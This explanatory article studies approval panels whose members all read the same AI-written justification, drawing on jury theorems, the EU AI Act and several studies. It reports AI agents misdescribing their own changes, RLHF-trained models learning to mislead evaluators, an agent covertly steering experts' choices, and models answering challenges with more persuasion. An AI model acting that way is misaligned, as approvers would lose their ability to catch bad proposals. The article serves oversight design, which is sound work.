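# Approvals by Several People Who Read the Same AI-Written Justification

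## Why several people sign off, and what changes when an AI writes the case

Many organisations let a risky action go ahead only after two or more people, its approvers, have agreed to it. Hospitals ask a second nurse or pharmacist to check certain dangerous drugs, system administrators need a colleague's consent before they run powerful commands, and software teams review a change before it reaches users. AI agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, now prepare some of the proposals for such actions. They also write the summary, reasons and recommendation that the approvers read, which together form the AI-written case. The raw record is the material that the case describes, such as code, logs, test results or patient files.

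An approver who reads only the case sees the proposal as the AI described it. If three approvers read the same case, one persuasive error can lead all three to sign, and a later auditor will see what looks like three separate checks.

### What a second signature is for

The most familiar reason to add an approver is to catch mistakes. If one approver consents to a proposal that should have been refused, the next may notice the problem. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the US Institute for Safe Medication Practices, collects studies of how well this works with drugs. In two of them, a second check found 95% of errors, which would cut an error rate of one in ten to one in 200. Other results are much weaker. In one simulation, nurses with a checklist caught 15% of the errors in which a drug was about to reach the wrong patient, and 80% once the checklist prompted them to verify the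 patient's identity. In another, a double check caught a third of dosing errors, while a single check caught 9%. These differences suggest that the value of a second check depends heavily on what the checker looks at.

Organisations also add approvers to stop one person acting alone. The security control catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes "dual authorization", which requires two authorised people to approve a privileged command before it runs. The aim is to reduce the risk from insiders who misuse their legitimate access. Since two insiders could collude, NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the duty. For this purpose, it is enough that the second signer is a different person who would refuse to join in an abuse, even if they notice nothing that the first signer missed.

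The remaining purpose is to spread responsibility, which ISMP says many practitioners see as the main point of a double check. People who decide together tend to feel less regret when a decision turns out badly, and they face less individual blame, which can make a hard decision bearable. But sharing responsibility can also make people look less carefully for mistakes. ISMP describes staff who rely on someone else to catch any error, and the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes* warns of the same false sense of security.

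Catching mistakes is the only purpose of having several approvers that requires them to judge independently. Even if three approvers believe the same false sentence, none of them can act alone, and they still share the blame.

Dual authorization guards against a lone insider among the signers. An AI agent that makes the proposal is not a signer, but it supplies what the signers read, so a harmful proposal can pass without any collusion among them. Rotating the signers does not help if each new signer receives the same text.

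### What independence means

Two approvers are independent if a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely, given whether the proposal is good or bad. Suppose Anna and Ben each approve one bad proposal in ten. If they are independent, Ben approves one in ten of the bad proposals that Anna approves, so about one bad proposal in a hundred gets both signatures. If he instead approves most of the bad proposals that she approves, his signature adds little, even though he still approves only one bad proposal in ten overall.

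The condition "given whether the proposal is good or bad" is needed because two competent approvers will agree most of the time, since both sign good proposals and refuse bad ones. An auditor can't tell from this agreement whether they are independent. The auditor needs to know whether they make mistakes on the same proposals.

In healthcare, "independent" usually describes a procedure. ISMP and the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service both define an independent check as two people verifying the work separately, neither knowing the other's result. In ISMP's example, a pharmacist recalculates a chemotherapy dose, prepares the syringe and compares it with the order. A nurse then recalculates the dose from the order and compares the answer with what the pharmacist dispensed. ISMP contrasts this with a colleague who holds up a syringe and a vial, says the syringe contains five units of insulin and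 asks for a check. The colleague has already suggested the answer, so the checker may repeat the same error. In a 2016 study that ISMP cites, only a quarter of practitioners thought independence was essential, and three-quarters preferred to do the check together.

Separating the checkers removes one cause of joint error, but others remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), an article on the mathematics of group decisions, warns that votes are not necessarily statistically independent just because the voters do not affect one another. A secret ballot stops one juror from swaying another, but a lying witness can still mislead all of them. If one juror gets the verdict wrong, it is more likely that the evidence was misleading, and therefore that the other jurors got it wrong too. A shared source is anything that several approvers rely on and that can mislead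 them together.

The definition of independence used here holds fixed only whether the proposal is good or bad. A misleading shared source therefore shows up as a failure of independence, which is what someone auditing a panel wants to detect. A definition that also held the shared evidence fixed could miss this failure. Among trials with the same convincing liar, for example, the jurors' remaining errors may well be unrelated, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each juror in those trials may also be wrong more often than right.

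ISMP draws a similar distinction from experience with medicines. Some errors start with one person, as when a pharmacist miscalculates a dose, and a second person will rarely make the same mistake. Others come from outside, such as from a badly designed label or unclearly presented information. Double checks are often less effective against these, even when two people check separately, because the second person sees the same label or information.

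### Three approvers and one two-page case

Suppose a hospital uses software to calculate medication doses, and an AI agent prepares an update to it. An engineer, a security officer and a clinical safety lead must all sign before the update goes live. Each reads the same two-page AI-written case, which describes the change, reports that the dosing tests passed and recommends release. The raw record consists of the altered code, the full test results, the access logs and the dosing tables.

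Suppose the tests covered only adults, and the update miscalculates doses for small children. The statement that the tests passed is true, and the engineer takes it as evidence that the code works. The security officer looks for changes to access rights, finds none described and leaves dosing to the others. The clinical safety lead knows that children need tests of their own, but the two pages do not mention which patients were included, and the lead assumes the tests covered everyone. All three sign. This is a joint miss, meaning a bad proposal that every required approver lets through.

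The approvers never conferred, so they would have satisfied a rule that only kept them apart. Their different training offers some protection. A clinical safety lead might well ask about children unprompted, and that question could stop the update. But the lead has to think of it, and two confident pages recommending release give little reason to look for it. Reading those pages puts each approver in much the same position as the nurse whose colleague has just said what is in the syringe.

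### A legal rule that requires separate checks

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act explicitly requires two separate human checks on the output of remote biometric identification systems. The Act's explanation of that term, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 17*, covers systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The European Commission's example is a system that compares a picture from a security camera with pictures from the internet. Face recognition at a stadium gate falls outside the definition if visitors have to step up to the camera.

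The European Commission's *Article 14* bars the organisation using such a system from acting on an identification unless it "has been separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons". Both people must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The two-person requirement does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under Union or national law.

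The rule exists because a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person concerned, according to the accompanying recital (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*). The recital also limits the burden of complying. The two people may come from the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and it could be enough for the system's logs to record their separate verifications automatically.

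These provisions specify how many people must check a match, but not what each must examine. Two operators who look at the same suggested match on the same screen, one after the other, have arguably verified it separately. A log would show two confirmations whether or not their errors were independent. Article 14(4)(b) requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can remain aware of over-reliance, the tendency to accept an AI's recommendation when it is wrong, but two people can both be aware of that tendency and still accept the same wrong match.

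The rule does not yet apply. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The new date for remote biometric identification is 2 December 2027, according to the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Article 14(5) would not cover the hospital's dosing update anyway, because the software doesn't identify people.

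### Three ways the case can mislead

In the hospital example, the AI made an honest omission. There is some evidence from software on how often AI agents misdescribe their own work. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests, which are proposed code changes awaiting review, from five AI coding agents. It scored each description on whether its length suited the size of the change, whether the file types it mentioned had changed, and whether its language fitted the kind of task. By this measure, 1.7% of the descriptions matched the code badly, ranging from 0.4% for one agent to 8.7% for another. Of 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions sorted by hand, 45.4% claimed changes that the agent had not made, and 22.0% understated the scope of the change.

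Reviewers seem to have noticed many of the bad descriptions, since they accepted 28.3% of the badly mismatched proposals and 80.0% of the rest. This offers an approval panel only limited reassurance. The study is observational, so something other than the description may explain the lower acceptance rate. The score is also crude. It detected only 55% of the clear mismatches in a hand-labelled sample of 600, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss subtle ones. Descriptions of work that does not exist are also fairly easy to spot compared with an omission, such as a true sentence about tests that leaves out the children.

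By contrast, *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) finds consistently high similarity in meaning between agents' descriptions and their edits, and concludes that the descriptions are generally coherent with the code. Both results can hold, because a description may closely match a change as a whole and still fail to mention the one line of code that should have kept it from being approved.

A case can also mislead because of how developers train the AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they approve of more likely. If a convincing wrong answer earns approval, training reinforces whatever made it convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this explanation by rewarding a model only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, while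 human approval rose slightly or fell. Evaluators' rate of accepting wrong work rose much less than it did under the usual, imperfect reward. On the question-answering task, the explanations became unconvincing, and evaluators more often marked themselves unsure. The results suggest that the usual reward had taught the model to exploit evaluators' weaknesses. This can happen without any intention to deceive, and a style that worked on many evaluators in training may well work on all three approvers in the hospital.

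Security specialists already list misplaced human trust as a separate risk. In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, published a list of ten risks for AI agents, the ninth of which is "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation". Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) summarise it in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*: "Confident, polished explanations misled human operators into approving harmful actions". They cite named incidents for six of the ten entries, but not for this one, so the summary is better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of how often operators are misled this way.

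Finally, the deception may be deliberate. The AI may conceal what the update does, or someone may have tampered with the agent so that its case serves an attacker. Sotiropoulos and colleagues include both possibilities in the OWASP list, as rogue agents and as agents whose goals an attacker has hijacked. A low rate of honest errors offers little assurance against deception, which can be harder to catch because a deceiver can choose what to misstate with the approvers in mind. Warnings do not reliably put people on guard. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how well people notice attacks that reach them through AI agents, found that security warnings often increased users' trust in the agent because they looked like a sign of transparency. Experiencing an attack had a stronger effect, and more than 90% of users who fell for one of the study's simulated attacks reported becoming more cautious,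 though they may still miss the next bad proposal.

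## Estimating how far an AI-written case moves one approver

A misleading case does harm only if it changes what an approver decides. For someone designing an approval process, the most useful figure would be the change in an approver's miss rate, which is the share of bad proposals (those the approver should refuse) that the approver signs. Suppose approvers who see only the raw record sign 10% of bad proposals, and comparable approvers who also read an AI-written case sign 30%. The case then leads approvers to sign 20 more of every hundred bad proposals.

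Researchers have partly measured how far an AI-written case moves one approver. One careful experiment varied an AI's recommendations at random, but every option was reasonable, so no participant could fail to catch a bad one. Other experiments gave people wrong answers and recorded how much they trusted or believed those answers, which commits a person to much less than signing an approval does.

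### An AI agent that took sides by coin flip

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) studied 50 professional analysts who spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. All of them practised causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. The study tested the assumption that when an expert works with an AI agent, the agent runs the numbers and the expert makes the decisions that matter. People usually assume this, according to Anthropic's post about the paper, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026).

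The analysts had to evaluate an advisory service that a fictional farming cooperative offered its members. The board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by roughly 3–4% and discontinue it otherwise. But the board had not defined productivity, so each analyst had to choose a measure. They then made three more such choices, each between two options that a competent analyst could defend, before giving a recommendation.

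For each analyst and decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to bring up that option when the decision arose and make the best honest case for it. The instructions barred it from lying, inventing data or concealing unfavourable results, and allowed it to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts knew or guessed that the agent had an assigned preference.

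A Chinese report on the study, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), gives the results for each of the four analytical decisions:

| Decision | The two options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How much each farm counts | All farms equally, or larger producers more | 90% |
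| How to compare farms | Changes over time, or a direct comparison with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Which farms the estimate covers | Enrolled farms only, or the whole membership | 81% |

Overall, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Because a coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, an analyst who ignored the agent would still have matched it half the time. The paper's main measure corrects for this by taking the share of analysts who chose an option when the agent favoured it and subtracting the share who chose the same option when the agent favoured the alternative. An overall match rate of 86% means these shares average 86% and 14%, a difference of 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83).

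If no analyst picked an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip determined 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, the analyst would have made the same choice whichever option the agent favoured, and half of those choices matched the agent's by chance.

In 77% of decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, according to KIberblick's German report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

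In the 38 cases where the analyst had already taken a side, the analyst switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. This gap is too large to attribute to chance, but its exact size is uncertain with so few cases. 新智元 describes one analyst who spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan before involving the agent. The agent then argued against two of the choices in the plan, and the analyst conceded in a single line.

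### The weaker effect on the final recommendation

The agent had less direct influence over the recommendation to the board. When it favoured expanding the service, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069. If the agent's preference made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time, which misses the conventional 5% threshold. They also estimated a 23-point effect on whether analysts recommended a policy that contradicted their own numbers, but this was again too uncertain to rule out chance.

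By this stage each analyst had an estimate, and the board's threshold left little room for argument about what to do with it. The agent had already helped to produce that estimate, so it could affect the recommendation even if people hold on to a clear number when an AI favors a different decision. Each of the four earlier choices could shift the estimate by several percentage points, enough to move it across the threshold in either direction. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences on those four choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

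An approver on the cooperative's board would receive only the finished report, in which the estimate and the recommendation agree. Comparing the two would reveal no problem, because the agent's influence came several steps earlier. Similarly, with the hospital's dosing update, checking whether the tests passed doesn't examine the earlier decision to test the software on adults.

### How the analysts explained their choices

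After the task, the analysts answered a questionnaire that asked why they had chosen each option over the other. They could not look back at their conversation with the agent. Most remembered their decisions correctly. In their explanations, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, while only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

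The figures do not quite establish that the analysts didn't know where their reasons came from. A person who asks why an analyst measured yield per hectare probably wants an argument for that measure, and an analyst convinced by the agent's argument could sincerely repeat it without naming the source. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along.

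Many approval forms ask the approver to give reasons, and a fluent, relevant reason looks to an auditor like evidence of independent thought. In this experiment, analysts could produce such reasons for options selected by a coin flip. Their confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had followed the agent. Analysts who followed it on all four analytical decisions averaged 71 out of 100 for confidence in the recommendation, and those who departed from it at least once averaged 73. The data scientist Stephen Turner similarly argues in *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

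### Influence where neither option is wrong

Both options were defensible, so an analyst who adopted the agent's preferred measure of productivity made no error. The experiment therefore measured the agent's influence, and the 86% does not estimate how often people would accept a bad recommendation.

The corresponding figure for bad proposals could be lower, because the raw record often contains evidence against a bad proposal. An attentive approver can find that evidence, and an honest agent would have to concede the point, as the instructions in this experiment allowed. But the figure could also be higher, because an approver reading a case that leaves out the decisive fact has less to object to than the analysts did, who had the data in front of them and could question the agent for as long as they liked.

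The result applies most directly to the parts of an approval that are judgement calls, such as how much testing is enough or which risks to compare. KIberblick points out that a review that looks only for errors will miss this kind of influence, because the decision contains no error. An organisation may still care, because if the agent's preferences settle what counts as enough testing, nobody in the organisation has really decided how much risk to accept.

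The researchers assigned the agent its preferences and told it to promote them, which probably made it a more persistent advocate than an ordinary assistant. But ordinary agents are not neutral. Without an assigned preference, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

Another weakness of the study is that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from looking at the data and then choosing the analysis with the most striking result, and registering late weakens that protection. The late registration matters more for borderline results, such as the effect on the final recommendation. It matters little for the 72-point effect, because few reasonable analyses would erase an effect whose confidence interval starts at 60.

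The comparison with analysts who worked without AI deserves much less weight. Of the eleven people who chose to do so, six (55%) made serious errors in method or code, compared with three of the 50 (6%) who used the agent. Median times were 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. In a group of eleven, one person changes the error rate by nine percentage points, and people who decline to use AI may differ from those who accept it in skill, motivation or familiarity with the tools. The coin-flip results avoid this self-selection problem because chance alone determined which preference each analyst met. The agent may well have prevented errors, which would be a good reason to keep using it.

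### Wrong answers with convincing explanations

To learn about misses, researchers need cases in which the AI is wrong. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave 205 people 40 multiple-choice questions each, on subjects ranging from medicine to law. Each question came with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten of the answers were right, and the other 30 were wrong but came with persuasive justifications written by a language model. Participants rated how much they trusted each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based their trust on.

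Participants pointed to the explanation in about 65% of trials, and this share was almost the same for right and wrong answers. In those trials, they gave wrong answers an average trust score of 4.53 and right answers 4.59, a difference that chance could easily produce. People who relied on the explanation apparently could not use it to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Participants who drew on their own knowledge did much better, rating their trust in wrong answers at 4.47 and in right answers at 5.76. But participants relied on their own knowledge in only about a fifth of the trials with wrong answers and a quarter of those with right ones. They trusted wrong answers about a point more on hard questions than on easy ones, presumably because they knew less to check the explanation against.

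The near-equal scores make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. They cover only trials in which the participant named the explanation as the basis for trust. Someone who spotted a wrong answer from memory would probably have named their own knowledge instead, which would have excluded that trial. The researchers had also discarded the least convincing explanations beforehand, so participants saw more convincing explanations than the average AI error would have. And a score of 4.5 is just above the middle of a seven-point scale, a lukewarm level of trust that might or might not be enough for someone to sign.

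Three-quarters of the answers in this study were wrong, whereas most proposals that reach an approval panel are presumably sound. Fan and colleagues found that participants gradually lost trust when they repeatedly noticed bad answers, and regained it over a run of good ones. An approver who has signed a long series of good proposals may therefore be less wary than these participants, even before frequent requests tire them.

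Every answer in that experiment came with an explanation, so the results can't show how much the explanation added to the answer alone. An earlier experiment, reported in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (2024), compared the two. Danry and colleagues showed news headlines to 1,192 people and collected 23,840 ratings of whether the headlines were true. An AI labelled each headline true or false, sometimes wrongly, and with or without an explanation. Wrong labels with deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines, and reduced belief in true ones, more than wrong labels alone. The deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones.

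One plausible reason is that a deceptive explanation can use whatever sounds best, while an honest one is limited to the available evidence, which may be thin or qualified. Readers did find explanations less credible when the stated reason did not logically support the label. However, people who scored well on tests of reflective thinking were not reliably protected against deceptive explanations.

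Judging a headline is very different from approving a request, because the reader has no raw record to consult and bears no responsibility for the answer. The explanations came from a model at the level of GPT-3, which is several generations old, and Danry and colleagues expected better models to produce more persuasive deceptions. They also could not tell whether deceptive explanations written by people would have the same effect. This matters to an organisation deciding whether to return to cases written by staff, since a colleague's misleading summary might sway an approver just as much.

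### When the approver pushes back

A doubtful approver can question the AI before signing, but this helps only if the answers make the problem clearer. Randazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, studied how 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried to validate GPT-4's output. When the consultants checked its claims or challenged its reasoning, the model often responded with more persuasion in favor of its original answer.

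An approver in this position ends up with more text supporting the proposal than before they raised the doubt. They may also feel they have examined the proposal, since they asked a hard question and received a detailed reply. The study describes how conversations unfolded and did not randomly assign some consultants to a less persuasive model, so it does not show how many wrong answers people accepted because of the extra persuasion. Newer models may also respond differently to a challenge. Still, the study is a reason not to count a conversation with the AI that wrote the case as a check on the case. An approver with a factual doubt is better off opening the raw record to settle it.

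### How training can reward persuasiveness

RLHF can reward a wrong answer for being convincing. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right, and evaluators approve 40 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Training then makes the wrong answers more convincing without increasing the number of right ones. Evaluators now approve 32 wrong answers and still approve 40 right ones. Approvals rise from 60 to 72, which looks like progress to a developer who counts only approvals. But the share of approved answers that are right falls from 67% to 56%, so an approval is weaker evidence that an answer is correct. This is most likely to happen on questions that are hard to answer but easy to write about, where better writing may be the quickest way to earn approval.

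Wen and colleagues observed this pattern in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After training on human feedback, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong work rose by 24.1% for questions about long texts and by 18.3% for programming. The 2024 study used models far weaker than current ones, so we can infer little about today's agents from the numbers themselves. The incentive to be convincing remains wherever developers reward a model for human approval of work that people can't fully check.

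*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports later, larger experiments in which 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. The researchers also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changing its instructions raised it by as much as 27%. Both methods worked largely by getting the model to supply more information. Where they made models more persuasive, they also tended to make the claims less accurate.

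The models in that study were instructed to change people's minds, which an agent that writes approval cases normally isn't. Changing political opinions also differs from getting a yes-or-no decision about a software update. The result is still a warning to developers and organisations about tuning such an agent on past approvals. Treating each signature as a success rewards the agent for every case that approvers accept, including those they should have refused. A case full of specific facts can seem well supported even when some of the facts are wrong.

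### Trained approvers with real responsibility

Most of these participants differed from professional approvers in what they knew and what they stood to lose. The analysts came closest in training, and about two-thirds had a postgraduate degree or at least six years of experience. According to another Chinese report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), none of research experience, self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI reliably changed how far they followed the agent. But a sample of 50 is too small to rule out a moderate benefit from experience. The analysts were experts in statistics but newcomers to farming, so they may have had few firm views about how a cooperative should measure productivity.

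Knowledge of the specific subject probably protects an approver better than general seniority does. That would fit both the analysts' results and the trust scores of the people who answered quiz questions from their own knowledge. In the hospital, the clinical safety lead is best equipped to resist a misleading sentence about children's doses. The engineer and the security officer are equally senior, but on that sentence they are in much the same position as the quiz participants who had only the explanation to rely on. An approver's signature may therefore be strong evidence about the part of a proposal they know well but weak evidence about the rest.

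Suggestion can sway professionals even in their own field. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, recounts an experiment in which estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience valued properties after researchers showed them manipulated listing prices. The prices swayed them as much as they swayed undergraduates. The students admitted the influence, while the estate agents mostly denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgement. In another study, 50 professional readers of mammograms examined cases with and without software that marks possible cancers. The six most skilled readers detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software. Both findings are evidence against relying on more experienced approvers to solve the problem, though six readers are a small group and neither a listing price nor a mark on an image is a written argument.

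The effect of real consequences is harder to predict. An approver who could lose a licence over a bad decision has a strong reason to open the raw record, which the participants who rated headlines did not have. The same approver may also have reasons to check less, such as a queue of other requests and two colleagues who will also sign. The experiments on analysts, quiz answers and headlines do not show which effect is stronger, so their percentages should not be used as an approver's miss rate in a risk calculation.

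Some of the findings transfer better than the percentages. It is reasonable to expect that a one-sided case will move trained approvers on judgement calls, that they will find errors harder to spot outside their own field, and that their stated reasons will reveal little about how much the case moved them. Each organisation has to measure the size of the effect for itself.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compares clinicians who receive one of three kinds of AI advice with clinicians who receive none, and counts how often each group selects an optimal treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It then compares the advised clinicians' decisions with a simulation in which they always follow the AI. If the advice is poor and the clinicians do better than the simulation, they are rejecting at least some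 of the bad advice. If they do no better, their judgement adds little protection. The same comparison would work for an approver who reads AI-written cases, provided that someone has independently established which proposals should have been approved.

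## Calculating how many independent approvals a panel provides

If approvers are independent, an organisation can calculate how often the whole panel misses a bad proposal by multiplying the rates at which each approver misses one. For example, if each of three independent approvers signs one bad proposal in five, all three sign 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8% of them. People who read the same AI-written case usually are not independent, so multiplying their rates usually gives the wrong answer. Research on juries shows how a shared source affects a group's reliability, and an auditor can use the same reasoning to express a panel's protection as a number of independent approvers.

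### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for consulting more people is a theorem that the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group that votes between two options, one of which is correct, and decides by majority. According to *Jury Theorems*, a book chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, Condorcet assumed that every voter has the same chance of choosing correctly, that this chance is greater than one half, and that the voters are independent. Under these assumptions, larger groups are more likely to be right than smaller ones, and the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as the group grows.

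If each voter is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, a majority of five 94.2%, and a majority of eleven 98.8%. Eleven voters reach the wrong answer only if at least six of them make a mistake on the same question, which rarely happens if their mistakes are unrelated.

The independence assumption fails when jurors all see the same misleading evidence. Even an overheated courtroom can break it by making them all concentrate badly. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore reject, for almost all real applications, the conclusion that huge groups are infallible, but they defend the more modest claim that larger groups tend to do better.

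### When every juror sees the same evidence

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) replaces Condorcet's independence assumption with one that suits a courtroom. In Condorcet's model, each vote responds directly to the truth, as if every juror had found a separate clue at the crime scene. In Dietrich and List's model, the truth influences the votes through evidence that all the jurors share. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, every juror hears about the same hair, so one juror's mistake is a sign that the others may have been misled too.

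The model makes three assumptions:

- The jurors' votes depend on the truth only through the shared evidence. A juror who had secretly witnessed the crime would violate this.
- Once the evidence is fixed, the jurors are independent. Any remaining differences come from individual lapses of attention or ways of interpreting what they heard.
- Whatever the evidence, each juror is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would. This observer draws the best possible conclusion from the evidence but does not know the truth.

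Dietrich and List prove that, as a jury grows, the chance that its majority is correct approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Evidence is misleading if even the ideal observer would draw the wrong conclusion from it. If the evidence is misleading in 15% of trials of guilty defendants, a very large jury will get about 15% of those trials wrong, however skilled its members are.

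Dietrich and List (2002) give the proof briefly in an earlier draft of the paper. It starts with a single, fixed body of evidence. Given that evidence, the jurors vote independently, and each has a better than even chance of agreeing with the ideal observer. By the law of large numbers, the share of jurors who agree settles above one half as the jury grows, so the majority almost certainly votes as the ideal observer would. That vote is correct unless the evidence is misleading. Averaging over all possible evidence gives the result.

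The theorem applies to approvers who read only an AI-written case, because the case is then their evidence. More approvers will bring the panel closer to the best possible reading of the case, but they cannot recover a fact that the case leaves out. An approver who opens the raw record violates the first assumption, which benefits the organisation.

Dietrich and List also calculate how confident a unanimous vote should make an outsider. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 proposals are good, and that an ideal reader of the case would approve 95% of the good ones and 15% of the 100 bad ones. That reader approves 855 good proposals and 15 bad ones, so 98.3% of the approved proposals are good. A unanimous panel of ordinary readers of the same case can't justify more confidence than that, however many of them sign, so it can't satisfy a policy that requires 99% confidence before a risky action.

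### How a veto differs from a majority vote

Condorcet's theorem and Dietrich and List's main result both concern majority votes. Approval panels for risky actions usually require everyone to agree, so one approver can stop a bad proposal even if all the others were misled. As long as each reader has some chance of refusing any given proposal, adding more readers will eventually stop almost all proposals, both good ones and bad ones with misleading justifications. The 98.3% limit in the example still applies, since it limits the share of approved proposals that are good.

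The choice of rule depends on which mistakes do more harm. *Inquiry and deliberation in judicial systems* (2016) uses computer simulations of juries to argue against requiring more than a simple majority, and finds little benefit in more than 12 to 15 jurors. An organisation whose worst outcome is releasing a dangerous software update may reasonably accept more wrongful refusals than a rule designed for overall accuracy would produce.

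### Three approvers who each miss one bad update in five

Suppose the hospital's AI agent prepares many updates to the dosing software, and the engineer, the security officer and the clinical safety lead must all sign each one. Each of them misses 20% of the bad updates. The figures in this example are invented to show how the calculation works.

If three approvers each missed 20% of bad updates independently, all three would miss 0.8% of them. Now suppose they all read the same AI-written case, which is highly misleading for 15% of bad updates. Each approver misses 90% of those updates and 7.65% of the other bad ones. Each still misses 20% overall, because 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.0765 = 0.20, so someone who tested the approvers one at a time could not tell this panel from an independent one.

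To find the joint miss rate, assume that the approvers are independent once the quality of the case is fixed, as in Dietrich and List's model. All three then sign 0.9³, or 72.9%, of the bad updates with highly misleading cases, but only 0.0765³, or about 0.04%, of the rest. The joint miss rate is:

0.15 × 0.729 + 0.85 × 0.0004 = 11.0%

This is almost fourteen times the rate for an independent panel. Nearly all of the joint misses come from the highly misleading cases, even though these make up less than a sixth of the bad updates.

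A fourth reader of the same case lowers the joint miss rate only from 11.0% to 9.8%. Most of the bad updates that get past the first three readers come with highly misleading cases, and the fourth reader misses 90% of those too. Twenty-eight readers of the same case would be needed to match the 0.8% joint miss rate of three independent approvers.

It helps much more to keep three approvers and give one of them independent evidence of equal quality. That approver still misses 20% of bad updates, but regardless of whether the case is misleading. The two approvers who still read the case jointly miss 12.6%, and the third misses 20% of those, so the joint miss rate falls to 2.5%. The gain depends on finding evidence that the AI's mistakes have not affected.

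The approvers would be independent if we counted only updates with highly misleading justifications, but each approver judges only 10% of those updates correctly. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe this as a general tension between independence and competence, the two assumptions of Condorcet's theorem.

### Better approvers on a worse panel

Suppose that before the hospital introduced the AI, each of the three approvers missed 30% of bad updates, and they worked independently. Their joint miss rate was 0.3³, or 2.7%. Reading the same AI-written case then cut each approver's miss rate to 20% but raised the joint miss rate to 11.0%. A trial that measured only individual performance would support using the AI, although about four times as many bad updates would get through.

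This comparison overstates the old panel's advantage, because colleagues who work without AI also share sources, such as training, test results and assumptions about which patients the software serves. If their misses overlapped enough, the old panel would do no better than the new one. With individual miss rates of 30%, the two panels would perform equally if the old panel's three approvers provided about as much protection as 1.8 independent ones.

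The result also depends on how often the case is highly misleading. If fewer than about 3.6% of bad updates came with such a case, and the other miss rates stayed the same, the panel with AI would do better than the three independent approvers without it. An organisation deciding whether to use AI-written cases therefore needs to know how often a bad proposal comes with a case that would fool almost anyone, which is hard to infer from the average quality of the cases.

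### The effective number of approvers

An auditor may want to summarise all this in one figure. The effective number of approvers is how many fully independent approvers would let through as many bad proposals as the actual panel does. If each approver misses a share p of bad proposals, then k independent approvers jointly miss p multiplied by itself k times. Setting this equal to the panel's actual joint miss rate and solving for k gives:

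effective number = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(individual miss rate)

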